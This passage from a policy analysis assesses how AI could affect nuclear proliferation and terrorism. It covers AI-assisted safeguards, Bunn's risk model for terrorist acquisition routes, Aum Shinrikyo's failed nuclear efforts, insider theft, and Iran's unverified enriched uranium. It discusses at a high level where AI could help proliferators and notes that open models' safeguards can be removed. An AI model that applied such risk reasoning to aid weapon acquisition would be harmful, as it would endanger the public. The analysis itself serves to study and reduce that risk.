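AI also helps the people who look for nuclear programmes. The clearest result so far comes from Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, which has to review thousands of hours of camera footage. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that picks out the moments when something relevant may have happened. It cut the number of events that needed close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, says the tool still spots everything that matters.

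The 98% figure measures saved labour, not the chance of catching a diversion. The cameras are also at declared sites, while the simulation is about secret programmes. Inspectors could use the saved time to look for undeclared work, but only if their employers let them.

For undeclared sites, analysts depend more on satellite images, trade records and published research. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, says the IAEA already uses AI on satellite images and scientific publications to check whether states' declarations are complete. Allison and Herzog cite work by Lee, Lim and Yim that combines econometrics with AI to study how trade affects proliferation. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. That averages about 15 for each of the 191 states where it made field checks. Commercial satellites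 can photograph a place every day, so faster analysis would help most if the agency could also buy many more images.

Large construction is hard to hide from satellites. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. But an enrichment hall under a mountain is harder to recognise than a silo. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground Iranian nuclear site. Grossi also saw movement there in satellite images, but inspectors did not know what was going on inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). In November, i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026)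 reported on another complex whose purpose was unclear from the images.

Better image analysis would not have answered those questions, because the images do not contain the necessary information. At Isfahan, the IAEA (2026) could observe regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex associated with highly enriched uranium, but it had to ask Iran for access to learn what was inside. AI can identify sites for inspectors to visit, but this is useful only if the government lets them in.

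AI could also make detection worse. The Oak Ridge report warns of faked information, including manipulated satellite images. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of an expert workshop in January 2025, adds that AI may also help with enrichment and reprocessing. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 senior experts for NTI and concluded in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that new technology undermines confidence in finding secret weapons programmes. They also expect cheap sensors and phone data to expose much more of what organisations do, which could help investigators find secret programmes whose employees carry phones.

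Governments may be slow to use the detection tools they already have. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, argues that software for spotting changes in satellite images is ready, but that US intelligence and defence agencies still rely mainly on people. Allison and Herzog see a similar lag among inspectors, where promising software can sit unused for years because of secrecy rules, testing requirements or bureaucracy. Some of that caution is sensible, because a false accusation against a government would be damaging. The Euratom tool, for example, was tested with inspectors for a long time. The January 2025 workshop concluded that AI could not replace the IAEA's inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. AI models have become much more capable since then, but governments would still have to accept their findings.

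Detection could also improve steadily rather than in occasional jumps. The simulation lets proliferators benefit from every advance in commercial AI while detectors wait for their next upgrade. *FATCAT*, a study of software for reviewing safeguards footage, uses general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, and a person checks the results. With such tools, detectors could benefit from commercial advances too. In the slow case, a steady gain of about 3 points a year would be just enough to keep detection ahead for the decade, compared with 9 points in total from the ordinary upgrades. In the fastest case, detectors would need about 55 points within three years. Nobody has measured how many points a tool like Euratom's would add.

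## Which barrier stops which actor

Allison and Herzog's simulation covers governments that try to produce fissile material in secret, not terrorists, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's workshops dealt with people who might steal material or sabotage a site. Both treat access to material as the main obstacle, but a change that makes it easier for a government to build a plant may do nothing to help a thief get into one. Much of the disagreement about physical barriers and institutional controls disappears once an assessor specifies who is trying to get a bomb.

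### Groups that have to steal or buy

A terrorist group cannot make fissile material, because producing it takes an industrial effort. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues in a chapter on nuclear alarmism that this will probably stay true for the foreseeable future. A terrorist group therefore has to steal the material, buy it from a thief, or get it from a government.

A gift from a government is the least likely of these routes. A government that handed over material would lose control of it, and if investigators traced an explosion back to that government, the retaliation would probably end its rule. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, uses a probability model to examine all the routes in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006).

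The NPT does little to stop terrorist groups from stealing or buying nuclear material, because they sign no treaties and inspectors check on governments. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) describes two fuel rods that vanished from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the late 1970s and went unaccounted for over two decades, despite IAEA safeguards. An Italian smuggling ring then sold one to undercover police. The rods held only a little low-enriched uranium, so the loss was not very dangerous. The treaty does help indirectly by limiting the number of countries that have material to steal.

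The risk of theft depends less on how much fissile material is stored than on how many sites hold it and how secure the least protected ones are. Bunn argues that if a site already holds enough for ten bombs, storing a hundred times as much there adds little to the danger.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's money could not buy

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a nuclear war, had far more money than most terrorist groups. RAND reports that it recruited more than 300 scientists, though none was clearly a nuclear physicist. Asahara took a delegation to Russia in 1992 and met senior politicians. The cult reportedly gave the head of Russia's Security Council between $500,000 and $1 million. American congressional investigators found that it had recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists.

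Another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, made eight trips to Russia in 1994. His notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million, although nobody knows whether that figure came from a real negotiation. Russian nuclear security was weak at the time, yet the cult got neither a weapon nor the material for one. According to RAND, this was because Russian officials would take Aum's money but would not sell it anything so sensitive.

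The cult also tried to start from raw uranium. A former member told VICE's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the first problem was Japan's lack of uranium. In 1993 the cult bought a sheep farm in Australia and looked for uranium there, but found little. Even with a rich deposit, it would have had no plant to enrich the uranium.

Aum's chemical programme, by contrast, produced the nerve agent sarin, which members released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Cato Institute cites an estimate that the cult spent $30 million making sarin. Aum was the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018).

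Other factors confound the comparison. Aum put most of its effort into chemical and biological weapons because they were easier, and many of its scientists had trained in medicine or biology. Asahara had also predicted that the final war would begin in 1995, which left little time for a nuclear programme. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the cult's engineering troubles on fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership. But the same leaders ran the chemical programme, so bad leadership can't fully explain why Aum produced a chemical weapon and not a nuclear one. NTI notes that the biological programme also failed, so the case doesn't show that biological weapons are easy for a rich group to make.

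The case of one private group suggests why chemical risk might rank above nuclear risk, even though neither chemical nor nuclear material copies itself. The group made sarin with its own money and staff, but it could not make fissile material and nobody would sell it any.

More information would probably not have got Aum a bomb. In 2000, Japanese police found that members had broken into computer networks and collected data on nuclear facilities in several countries, but this had brought them no material. A capable AI model might have told Aum early on that the sheep farm would not lead to a bomb. The cult could then have spent the money on sarin, so good advice about nuclear weapons might have made it a greater chemical threat.

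### Bunn's probability model

Bunn's model starts with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Its other inputs are the yearly chance that each group makes a serious attempt to acquire material or a weapon, the chance that the attempt succeeds, the chance that the group ends up with a working weapon, and the chance that it delivers and detonates the weapon.

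As "one plausible estimate", Bunn assumes two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can take one of four routes:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
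| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

An attempt therefore has a 20% chance of succeeding. Bunn gives the group a 40% chance of then having a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering it:

chance that one attempt ends in an explosion = 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056

chance of an explosion in one year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

chance in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

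In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts how likely a nuclear attack was in the next ten years, and their average answer was, by coincidence, also 29%.

AI could most obviously raise the 40% chance that a group with material ends up with a working weapon. The next table shows the effect of doubling only that chance, first with Bunn's figure for acquisition and then with much lower ones. The 29% is Bunn's own result, and the other results follow from his equation.

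| Chance that an attempt gets material | Ten-year risk, 40% chance of a working weapon | Ten-year risk, 80% chance of a working weapon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 51% | 22 points |
| 2% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 3.2 points |
| 0.2% | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0.33 points |

Better technical help nearly doubles the risk in every row, but the absolute increase is small if material is very hard to get. With Bunn's numbers, the increase is very large. The argument that AI matters little because material is the bottleneck holds only if the chance of acquiring material is far below 20%.

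Better security would lower the risk about as much as AI help with building a weapon would raise it. Bunn supposes that better security halves the chance of success for both kinds of theft, cuts it by 40% for black-market purchases and discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk then falls from 29% to 14%. If AI also doubled the chance of a working weapon, the risk would rise back to about 27%.

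AI might also change how often groups try. Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they will succeed. Doubling the attempts to 1.2 a year would raise the ten-year risk to 50%, about as much as doubling the chance of a working weapon would. This assumes the extra attempts are as competent as the others. A chatbot that only made unskilled people overconfident would add less risk.

### Critics of the numbers

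John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks estimates like Bunn's are far too high. In *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2009), he calls the likelihood that terrorists will build or acquire a bomb "vanishingly small" and doubts that a true black market in nuclear materials exists. According to the Cato Institute chapter, a group must first corrupt insiders without anyone informing on it, avoid buying something worthless, and move the material while the authorities search for it. It then needs skilled people who will work in secret for months or longer. Known thefts of highly enriched uranium total less than 16 pounds, under a third of the IAEA's significant quantity, and none of the thieves had a buyer waiting.

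Long chains of obstacles easily produce tiny probabilities. An actor with a one-in-three chance at each of twenty steps has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of completing them all. But a group that gets through the first ten steps is probably much better than average at the rest, so using the same low odds for every step can make the estimate far too low.

The critics' case also depends partly on how many people a plot needs, since any of them could talk. If an AI model replaced a few of the specialists, the group would have fewer people to recruit and keep quiet. But it would still need insiders to get the fissile material out.

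Experts also disagree about whether a group that stole fissile material could build a weapon. The Cato Institute cites two Swiss government physicists who think a non-state group could hardly do so. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study which concluded that a small group potentially could. AI has more room to increase the risk if the physicists are right, so a sceptic who relies on technical difficulty should worry more about AI than one who relies on guards. If a group with material has only a 4% chance of building a working weapon today, a model that raised it to 40% would multiply the risk by about ten. If the chance is already 40%, no model could multiply it by more than two and a half.

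Others accept Bunn's method but not his input numbers. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called his calculation plausible but favoured odds ten times lower than those under discussion, because fissile material is so hard to acquire. In Bunn's model, dividing the chance of acquisition by ten lowers the ten-year risk to 3.3%.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to putting any number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They call it a "virtual risk", meaning there is too little data to give it a meaningful probability, and their typical example of such a risk is an invasion by hostile aliens. They point out that Bunn's black-market figures are based on only two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, neither of which obtained any material.

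Downes and Hobbs compare published estimates that range from one in three billion a year, which they attribute to Mueller, to better than even, from Graham Allison of Harvard (not the Allison who wrote with Herzog). They treat Graham Allison's estimate as yearly, but in the passage the Cato Institute quotes, it covers a decade, which works out to about 7% a year. Even then, the highest estimate is more than a hundred million times the lowest. Downes and Hobbs would use models to find out where experts disagree, and Bunn gives this as one purpose of his own model.

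The twenty years without an attack since Bunn's article are weak evidence against a risk of 29% per decade, because at that rate the chance of no attack in two decades would have been about 50%. They are stronger evidence against the highest estimates. NDU Press (2018) published an argument that a 10% yearly risk makes an attack almost certain within 50 years. At that rate, the chance of no attack from 2006 to 2026 would have been only 12%.

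Even a low estimate can justify spending on guards. Bunn assumes an attack would cost $4 trillion, so at a risk of 1% per decade, he puts the expected cost at $4 billion a year.

### A state with little nuclear industry

A government with hardly any nuclear industry can still try to build a plant, because it has territory, tax revenue and its own police, which a terrorist group lacks. The engineer's reasons apply most to this actor. Mueller thinks forecasters have often overestimated what countries can do because they overlook the expense and organisational difficulty. Kemp's history suggests that a well-run country can overcome at least some of these obstacles, while Hymans's suggests that a badly run one may spend decades failing.

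Export controls and foreign intelligence probably work better against a country without power reactors than against one with a large civilian programme, because a country without reactors would find it hard to explain an order for enrichment equipment. If that country has joined the NPT, a secret plant would also break its safeguards agreement. Its government might try to skip production by using research-reactor fuel, as Iraq did, but removing highly enriched uranium from research reactors closes off that option.

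AI would probably ease the shortage of skilled staff first, because it could do some of the engineering. If the country could then make more of its own parts, export controls would become less effective. Neither change would help much if the ruler kept interfering in technical decisions.

AI could plausibly matter more for this kind of state than for any other actor, but the published tests hardly cover such states. Amazon tested volunteers without specialist knowledge, and Google's threshold leaves out well-resourced actors such as states. A low score on either test is weak evidence of what a government laboratory could do with the same model over five years.

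### A state that already enriches or reprocesses

A country that runs its own enrichment or reprocessing plant can already make fissile material, so scarcity doesn't stop it from building a bomb. It holds back because it has decided not to build one, and because inspections would warn other countries if it changed its mind.

Many capable countries have made that decision. A Cato Institute chapter notes that Canada could easily have had nuclear weapons by the 1960s but never tried, and that Italy and Norway never even considered them. According to the chapter, most leaders who look into nuclear weapons find them dangerous, distasteful, costly and likely to anger the neighbours. Mueller therefore thinks non-proliferation policy has had only modest success, much of which might have happened anyway.

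He adds that strenuous efforts to stop a country can make it want a bomb more. If so, the threat of consequences behind inspections may sometimes weaken a country's own restraint. The cases cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows what the same governments would have done under less pressure.

For this actor, the first barrier to fail would be its own decision not to build a bomb, perhaps after a neighbour built one or an ally withdrew its protection. Inspections might keep working for a while longer, but they could only give other governments time to respond. AI would add little to the country's ability to produce fissile material, which its own engineers can already manage. It could help conceal the programme or speed up the remaining weapon work, though the IAEA's timetable already assumes that the non-nuclear work is complete. If a developer made its model refuse every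 nuclear question, the risk from such a state would hardly change.

### Insiders and the sites they work in

An employee with authorised access is already past the fences and the guards. In Bunn's example, theft with an insider's help accounts for 9 of the 20 percentage points, more than any other route. He also reports that an insider had helped in the known thefts by outsiders.

The remaining barriers are mostly institutional. Managers can limit how many people have access and require two people to be present. Good accounting makes it more likely that somebody notices missing material. The Cato Institute adds that investigators would look first at the few people who could have helped, especially anyone who suddenly seemed rich.

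An insider must also find a buyer, which is a barrier separate from guards. A Russian court heard in 2003 that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium for a foreign client. Bunn thinks that case may have had a terrorist link, but he found no confirmed successful theft that terrorists had instigated. As he acknowledges, thieves who already had buyers might be the ones nobody caught, so the record may overstate this barrier.

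Trust in the staff would probably fail first, because employees can be bribed or blackmailed, or can act out of ideological conviction. AI could add to this risk by helping outsiders deceive or recruit employees, a concern nuclear security experts raised in the Vienna Center's 2025 consultations.

Lackner and Kara, like the Forum, report that the experts expected AI to help mainly with preparing an attack, and to support familiar methods more than new ones. They add that an attacker would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk sites. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift large amounts of data.

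Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear security community must share responsibility for the risk, but that the nuclear side will have to do most of the work. Developers cannot design safeguards for every kind of facility, partly because the facilities keep their arrangements secret. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards. Lackner and Kara therefore want site operators to plan for attackers who have capable AI, revise those plans as models improve, and stay in regular, informal contact with developers. They also suggest that governments reconsider how much information they publish about nuclear sites.

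This advice addresses the threat from groups and insiders, whom guards and managers can stop. It would do nothing to stop a government that owns the plant and employs the guards.

| Actor | Barriers that hold | What would probably fail first | What AI could plausibly add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | It cannot produce material, guards protect existing stocks, and sellers are scarce | Guarding at the least protected sites | Planning and technical help, which matter little while material stays out of reach |
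| State with little nuclear industry | The plant, skilled staff and organisation it would need, reinforced by export controls and detection | The shortage of skilled staff, then export controls | Engineering help and faster recovery from mistakes |
| State that already enriches or reprocesses | Political choice, with inspections to give warning | Political choice | Little for production, perhaps some help with weapon work or concealment |
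| Insider at a facility | Limited access, accounting, watchful colleagues and the lack of a buyer | Trust in the staff | Help for outsiders who want to deceive or recruit employees |

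## What follows if inspections and treaty commitments weaken

In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has built up such a stock, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had checked nearly all of it by then but have not seen any of it since.

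### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and soon withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspections then partly recovered. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had missed, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board of Governors asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. UN sanctions had returned by then. Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that six reinstated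 Security Council resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are valid.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped throughout Iran. In early June inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, which held none of the missing uranium. They then had no access to any declared site for three months. Murphy reported that they again inspected only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

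The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium. It has no unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits since its last measurement, so inspectors would have to find the containers and measure everything again. If some uranium were missing, they would also have to work out whether Iran had moved it or the bombs had buried it. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so inspectors should have checked this stock about seventeen times since the strikes.

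The agency also doesn't know what equipment Iran has left. It has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA report from November quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

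Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the alleged non-compliance stems from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). His argument has some force for the bombed sites, since few governments would readily disclose where their surviving uranium is while they expect another raid. But other problems came before the attacks. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strike, because of undeclared material and activities. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years earlier.

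The IAEA Board was slow to act on its finding that Iran was in breach. Its rules oblige it to report a breach to the Security Council, but it held off at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. That was fifteen months after the finding, although by the IAEA's own timetable a prepared government could turn the material Iran held into weapon parts within weeks. At the Security Council in October, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. By mid-November the agency was asking for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

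### Leaving the treaty with three months' notice

Article X of the NPT lets any member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but nobody has to approve its reasons. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the treaty, so the inspectors' legal right to enter normally ends when the state leaves.

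Some Iranian politicians want to use this clause. Lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board on 20 September 2026, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reported that many supporters thought staying in would bring only losses. The deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, then promised that parliament would consider the proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November a senior lawmaker still called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

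Another lawmaker, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would not leave the treaty because more senior officials had ruled it out. He thinks Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating the matter could be harmful, as reported in Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He speaks for himself, and his remark isn't evidence of a plan, but it shows why treaty membership can be a poor sign of restraint. A government that keeps inspectors out while staying in the treaty avoids the alarm that announcing a withdrawal would cause. Leaving would change Iran's legal obligations considerably but would hardly affect how much inspectors can see of its uranium.

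North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It first gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it had to wait only the one day left from its 1993 notice. Most other governments that accepted the withdrawal dated it to April. Treaty members have never agreed on North Korea's status, and the UN still includes it in its count of 191 parties.

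North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, 45 months after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Production time explains only a small part of the delay. The country already had a stock of spent reactor fuel, which inspectors had kept under seal since 1994, and by its own account it had finished separating the plutonium by October 2003. Sanctions do not explain the rest. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until July 2006, after missile launches, and no broad ones until after the nuclear test.

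That leaves about three years, which North Korea probably spent on both weapon work and political calculation. It was in talks with five other governments for much of that time and claimed to have weapons as early as February 2005, so it may have been able to test sooner. But the explosion was unexpectedly small, which suggests that North Korea was still having technical problems. The gap therefore isn't a measure of how long the world has to act after a withdrawal. None of the other governments persuaded or forced North Korea to stop during that time.

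### Strain elsewhere in the system

NPT members hold a review conference every five years, and the one that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail to agree on a document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

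Members' legal obligations remain even though the review conference did not agree on an outcome document, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). No inspection depended on the document, so the immediate effect is smaller than the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, suggested when he called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The lack of a document matters more as a sign that members could not agree on what to say about a country that had shut inspectors out, or about countries that had bombed sites under inspection. They will not hold another review conference until 2031.

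Politicians in some countries under American protection have also talked openly about nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build its own if the North Korean threat grew. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, about three quarters of South Koreans supported the idea. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons. These statements don't commit either country to building a weapon, and Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a South Korean bomb. Neither country runs a commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, so both would still need years to make the fissile material. But the statements matter because political choice is the main barrier for a capable ally.

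Inspections could also weaken less visibly, through a lack of money. The IAEA's member states have kept its regular budget nearly flat after inflation for decades, and the United States pays about a quarter of it. The largest share of the budget goes to safeguards. If inspectors had to cut their measurements by a quarter, they would measure 52 containers instead of 69 in the earlier example of a store with 100. Their chance of picking at least one of two empty ones would fall from 91% to 77%. A government thinking of cheating might not notice the difference, but a series of such cuts would weaken inspections further without anyone deciding to end them.

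### When inspectors lose sight of one country's material

The government that holds the material gains most when inspections and treaty commitments weaken, as they already have in Iran. How soon Iran could benefit depends on what survived the bombing. It would probably want to enrich its 60% uranium further before using it in a weapon, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran could need years if it has to rebuild, but far less time if it has a working plant that nobody has found. The IAEA can't tell which is true.

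Iran made its uranium without AI, so AI adds little to the material itself, but a model could help with rebuilding. Israel killed a number of senior Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and a capable model might do some of their calculation and fault-finding. Allison and Herzog expect this kind of substitution, though a model could not replace the scientists' experience of running the plants. AI might also shorten the remaining weapon work. North Korea took three years to go from separated plutonium to a test. If AI had halved that time, North Korea would have needed 18 months, about as long as Iran has now gone without proper inspections.

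Weaker inspections help thieves less than they help Iran, because inspectors never guarded the uranium. Their counts would still have revealed a missing container, though, and a war gives an insider more chances to take one. The IAEA's June report mentions no theft, but the agency would have no way of knowing if one had occurred. A group that obtained the uranium would gain more from a capable AI model than Iran would, because it has fewer specialists of its own.

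Iran's neighbours also have to guess. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow suit as soon as possible. He was speaking about an actual bomb, but without inspections a government may have to decide whether to follow based on suspicion.

### When several states leave

A state that leaves the NPT is freed from its treaty commitments but does not gain secrecy. It must give three months' notice, and intelligence services will then watch it more closely. States that already enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel would benefit soonest. A country without a plant would still have to build one, which other countries would see and its allies would probably oppose.

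A country that refused all inspection would also immediately lose most of its foreign nuclear fuel, because treaty members may supply nuclear material only under safeguards. South Korea, for example, gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors that run on imported fuel. This dependence would restrain such countries even if nobody imposed sanctions, and it probably restrains them more than Article X does. It would restrain Iran less, because Iran can enrich uranium itself.

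The larger danger may come from neighbours that stay in the treaty and start work in secret. Allison and Herzog's simulation gives each of ten countries a 0.5% yearly chance of starting a secret programme. If withdrawals nearby raised that chance to 5% for three of them, the ten would make an average of 0.185 attempts a year instead of 0.05, almost four times as many. Going from slow AI progress to the fastest adds 0.23 undetected attempts over a decade at the original rate, and about 0.85 at the higher one. These results depend more on the invented 5% than on anything about the AI models, but in this example AI's contribution grows when more governments want a bomb.

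AI would save some time for those of these countries that have an experienced nuclear industry. It might save several years for a country that had never run a large nuclear project, if it helped engineers find their mistakes, but the programme would still take a very long time. In the first year or two after a wave of treaty withdrawals, what happened would depend almost entirely on politics.

### When inspection ends generally

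If the IAEA stopped inspecting, most countries would probably do nothing for a while, because most do not want a bomb. The harm would come as governments stopped believing one another. Argentina and Brazil could still inspect each other's sites under their own agreement, but few other rivals have one.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, but most members seem to have complied. A nuclear treaty without inspectors might work similarly, with most members complying and a few committing large violations that others discover late. Those violations might be discovered sooner than biological ones, because a nuclear programme is harder to hide.

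States that already have plants and stocks of nuclear material could move fastest, within weeks or months on the IAEA's assumptions, if they had already prepared the other parts of a weapon. States with little nuclear industry would gain more in the long run. They could build full-size plants without accounting to anyone for the output, and the rule that exports must go to safeguarded uses would mean little without inspections. Exporters could respond by refusing to sell, which would keep some pressure on these states.

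AI could help a nuclear weapons program most if inspections and treaty commitments weakened. A country short of nuclear experts would have many years to try, fail and ask a model what went wrong, and models would keep improving in the meantime. AI would also help outsiders find suspicious sites, but nobody would have the right to enter them.

Terrorist groups would gain only indirectly, because each country's guards would still protect its fissile material. But a government that no longer had to account for its material to an outside body might count it less carefully, which would make it easier for an insider to steal some. Every new national stockpile would also be one more place to steal from.

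### Ratings that change while the model stays the same

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI model raises a government's chance of finishing a nuclear weapon from 50% to 60% if nobody stops it. If other governments would detect and stop nine in ten such programmes, the overall chance rises from 5% to 6%, so the model adds one percentage point. If inspections weaken and they stop only half, the chance rises from 25% to 30%, so the same model adds five points. In this example, weaker inspections increase the risk more than the model does, adding 20 points even without it.

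A risk rating based on expected harm should go up when inspections weaken. But Google's threshold leaves out well-resourced actors such as states, so inspectors could lose track of all of Iran's uranium without affecting the company's rating, unless that also made the uranium easier to steal. A wave of treaty withdrawals would affect the rating if it led to new stockpiles in badly guarded places.

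OpenAI's definition should respond more directly to weaker inspections because it includes a condition about "remaining undetected", but that wording is hard to apply to Iran. Iran's nuclear programme is publicly known and several governments watch it constantly, yet the IAEA can't say where the uranium is. A strict reader would call the programme detected, while someone more worried about a hidden plant would not. A state that had given notice under Article X would hardly count as undetected, even though it might be closer to a bomb than Iran. Since OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, none of this would change a published rating.

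A test like Amazon's would give the same result before and after inspections weakened, so an unchanged score would not mean the danger had stayed the same.

### Whether spies, threats and physics would be enough

A sceptic could reply that inspectors were never the main protection. Without them, intelligence services would still watch, governments would still fear an attack, and fissile material would still be hard to make. Iran has been a test case for nearly 18 months, and it has not detonated a nuclear bomb or left the treaty.

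Intelligence services have a good record in Iran. In 2009 the American, British and French governments exposed the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain and had declared to the IAEA only days before. Israel and the United States evidently knew enough in 2025 to wreck the main plants, and they may also know where the plant at Isfahan is, even though the IAEA does not. But inspectors had visited some of the sites they struck for years and described them in detailed reports. The longer inspectors stay away, the more dated that information becomes and the less intelligence services can use it to check their own findings.

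The threat of force may well explain why senior officials in Tehran do not want to leave the NPT, but neither the threat nor sanctions have brought the inspectors back. The United States and Israel went to war again eight months after the first strikes, which suggests they did not think those strikes had been enough. Bombing may also have strengthened the argument within Iran for a deterrent. Nobody outside the Iranian leadership can weigh these effects against each other.

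The physical difficulty of making weapons material still protects against a country starting from nothing, but much less against one with a stock of 60% enriched uranium, because most of the hard work is already done. The strikes restored some of that difficulty by destroying plants, which will last until Iran rebuilds them, whatever happens to the treaty.

The time that has passed only weakly supports the sceptic. North Korea needed 45 months even though no one was bombing it. Before June 2025, Iran had both the uranium and the plants but held back from building a bomb, so its restraint since then may owe more to an old political decision than to any of the three protections.

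Inspectors are also better than intelligence services at showing that a country has no secret weapons programme. In early 2003 IAEA inspectors in Iraq reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The American and British governments believed their own intelligence instead and invaded, but the inspectors turned out to be right. American satellites and spies may reveal a great deal about Iran today, but without inspections Saudi Arabia would have to trust Washington's account of what they found.

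## What follows if more countries can enrich or reprocess

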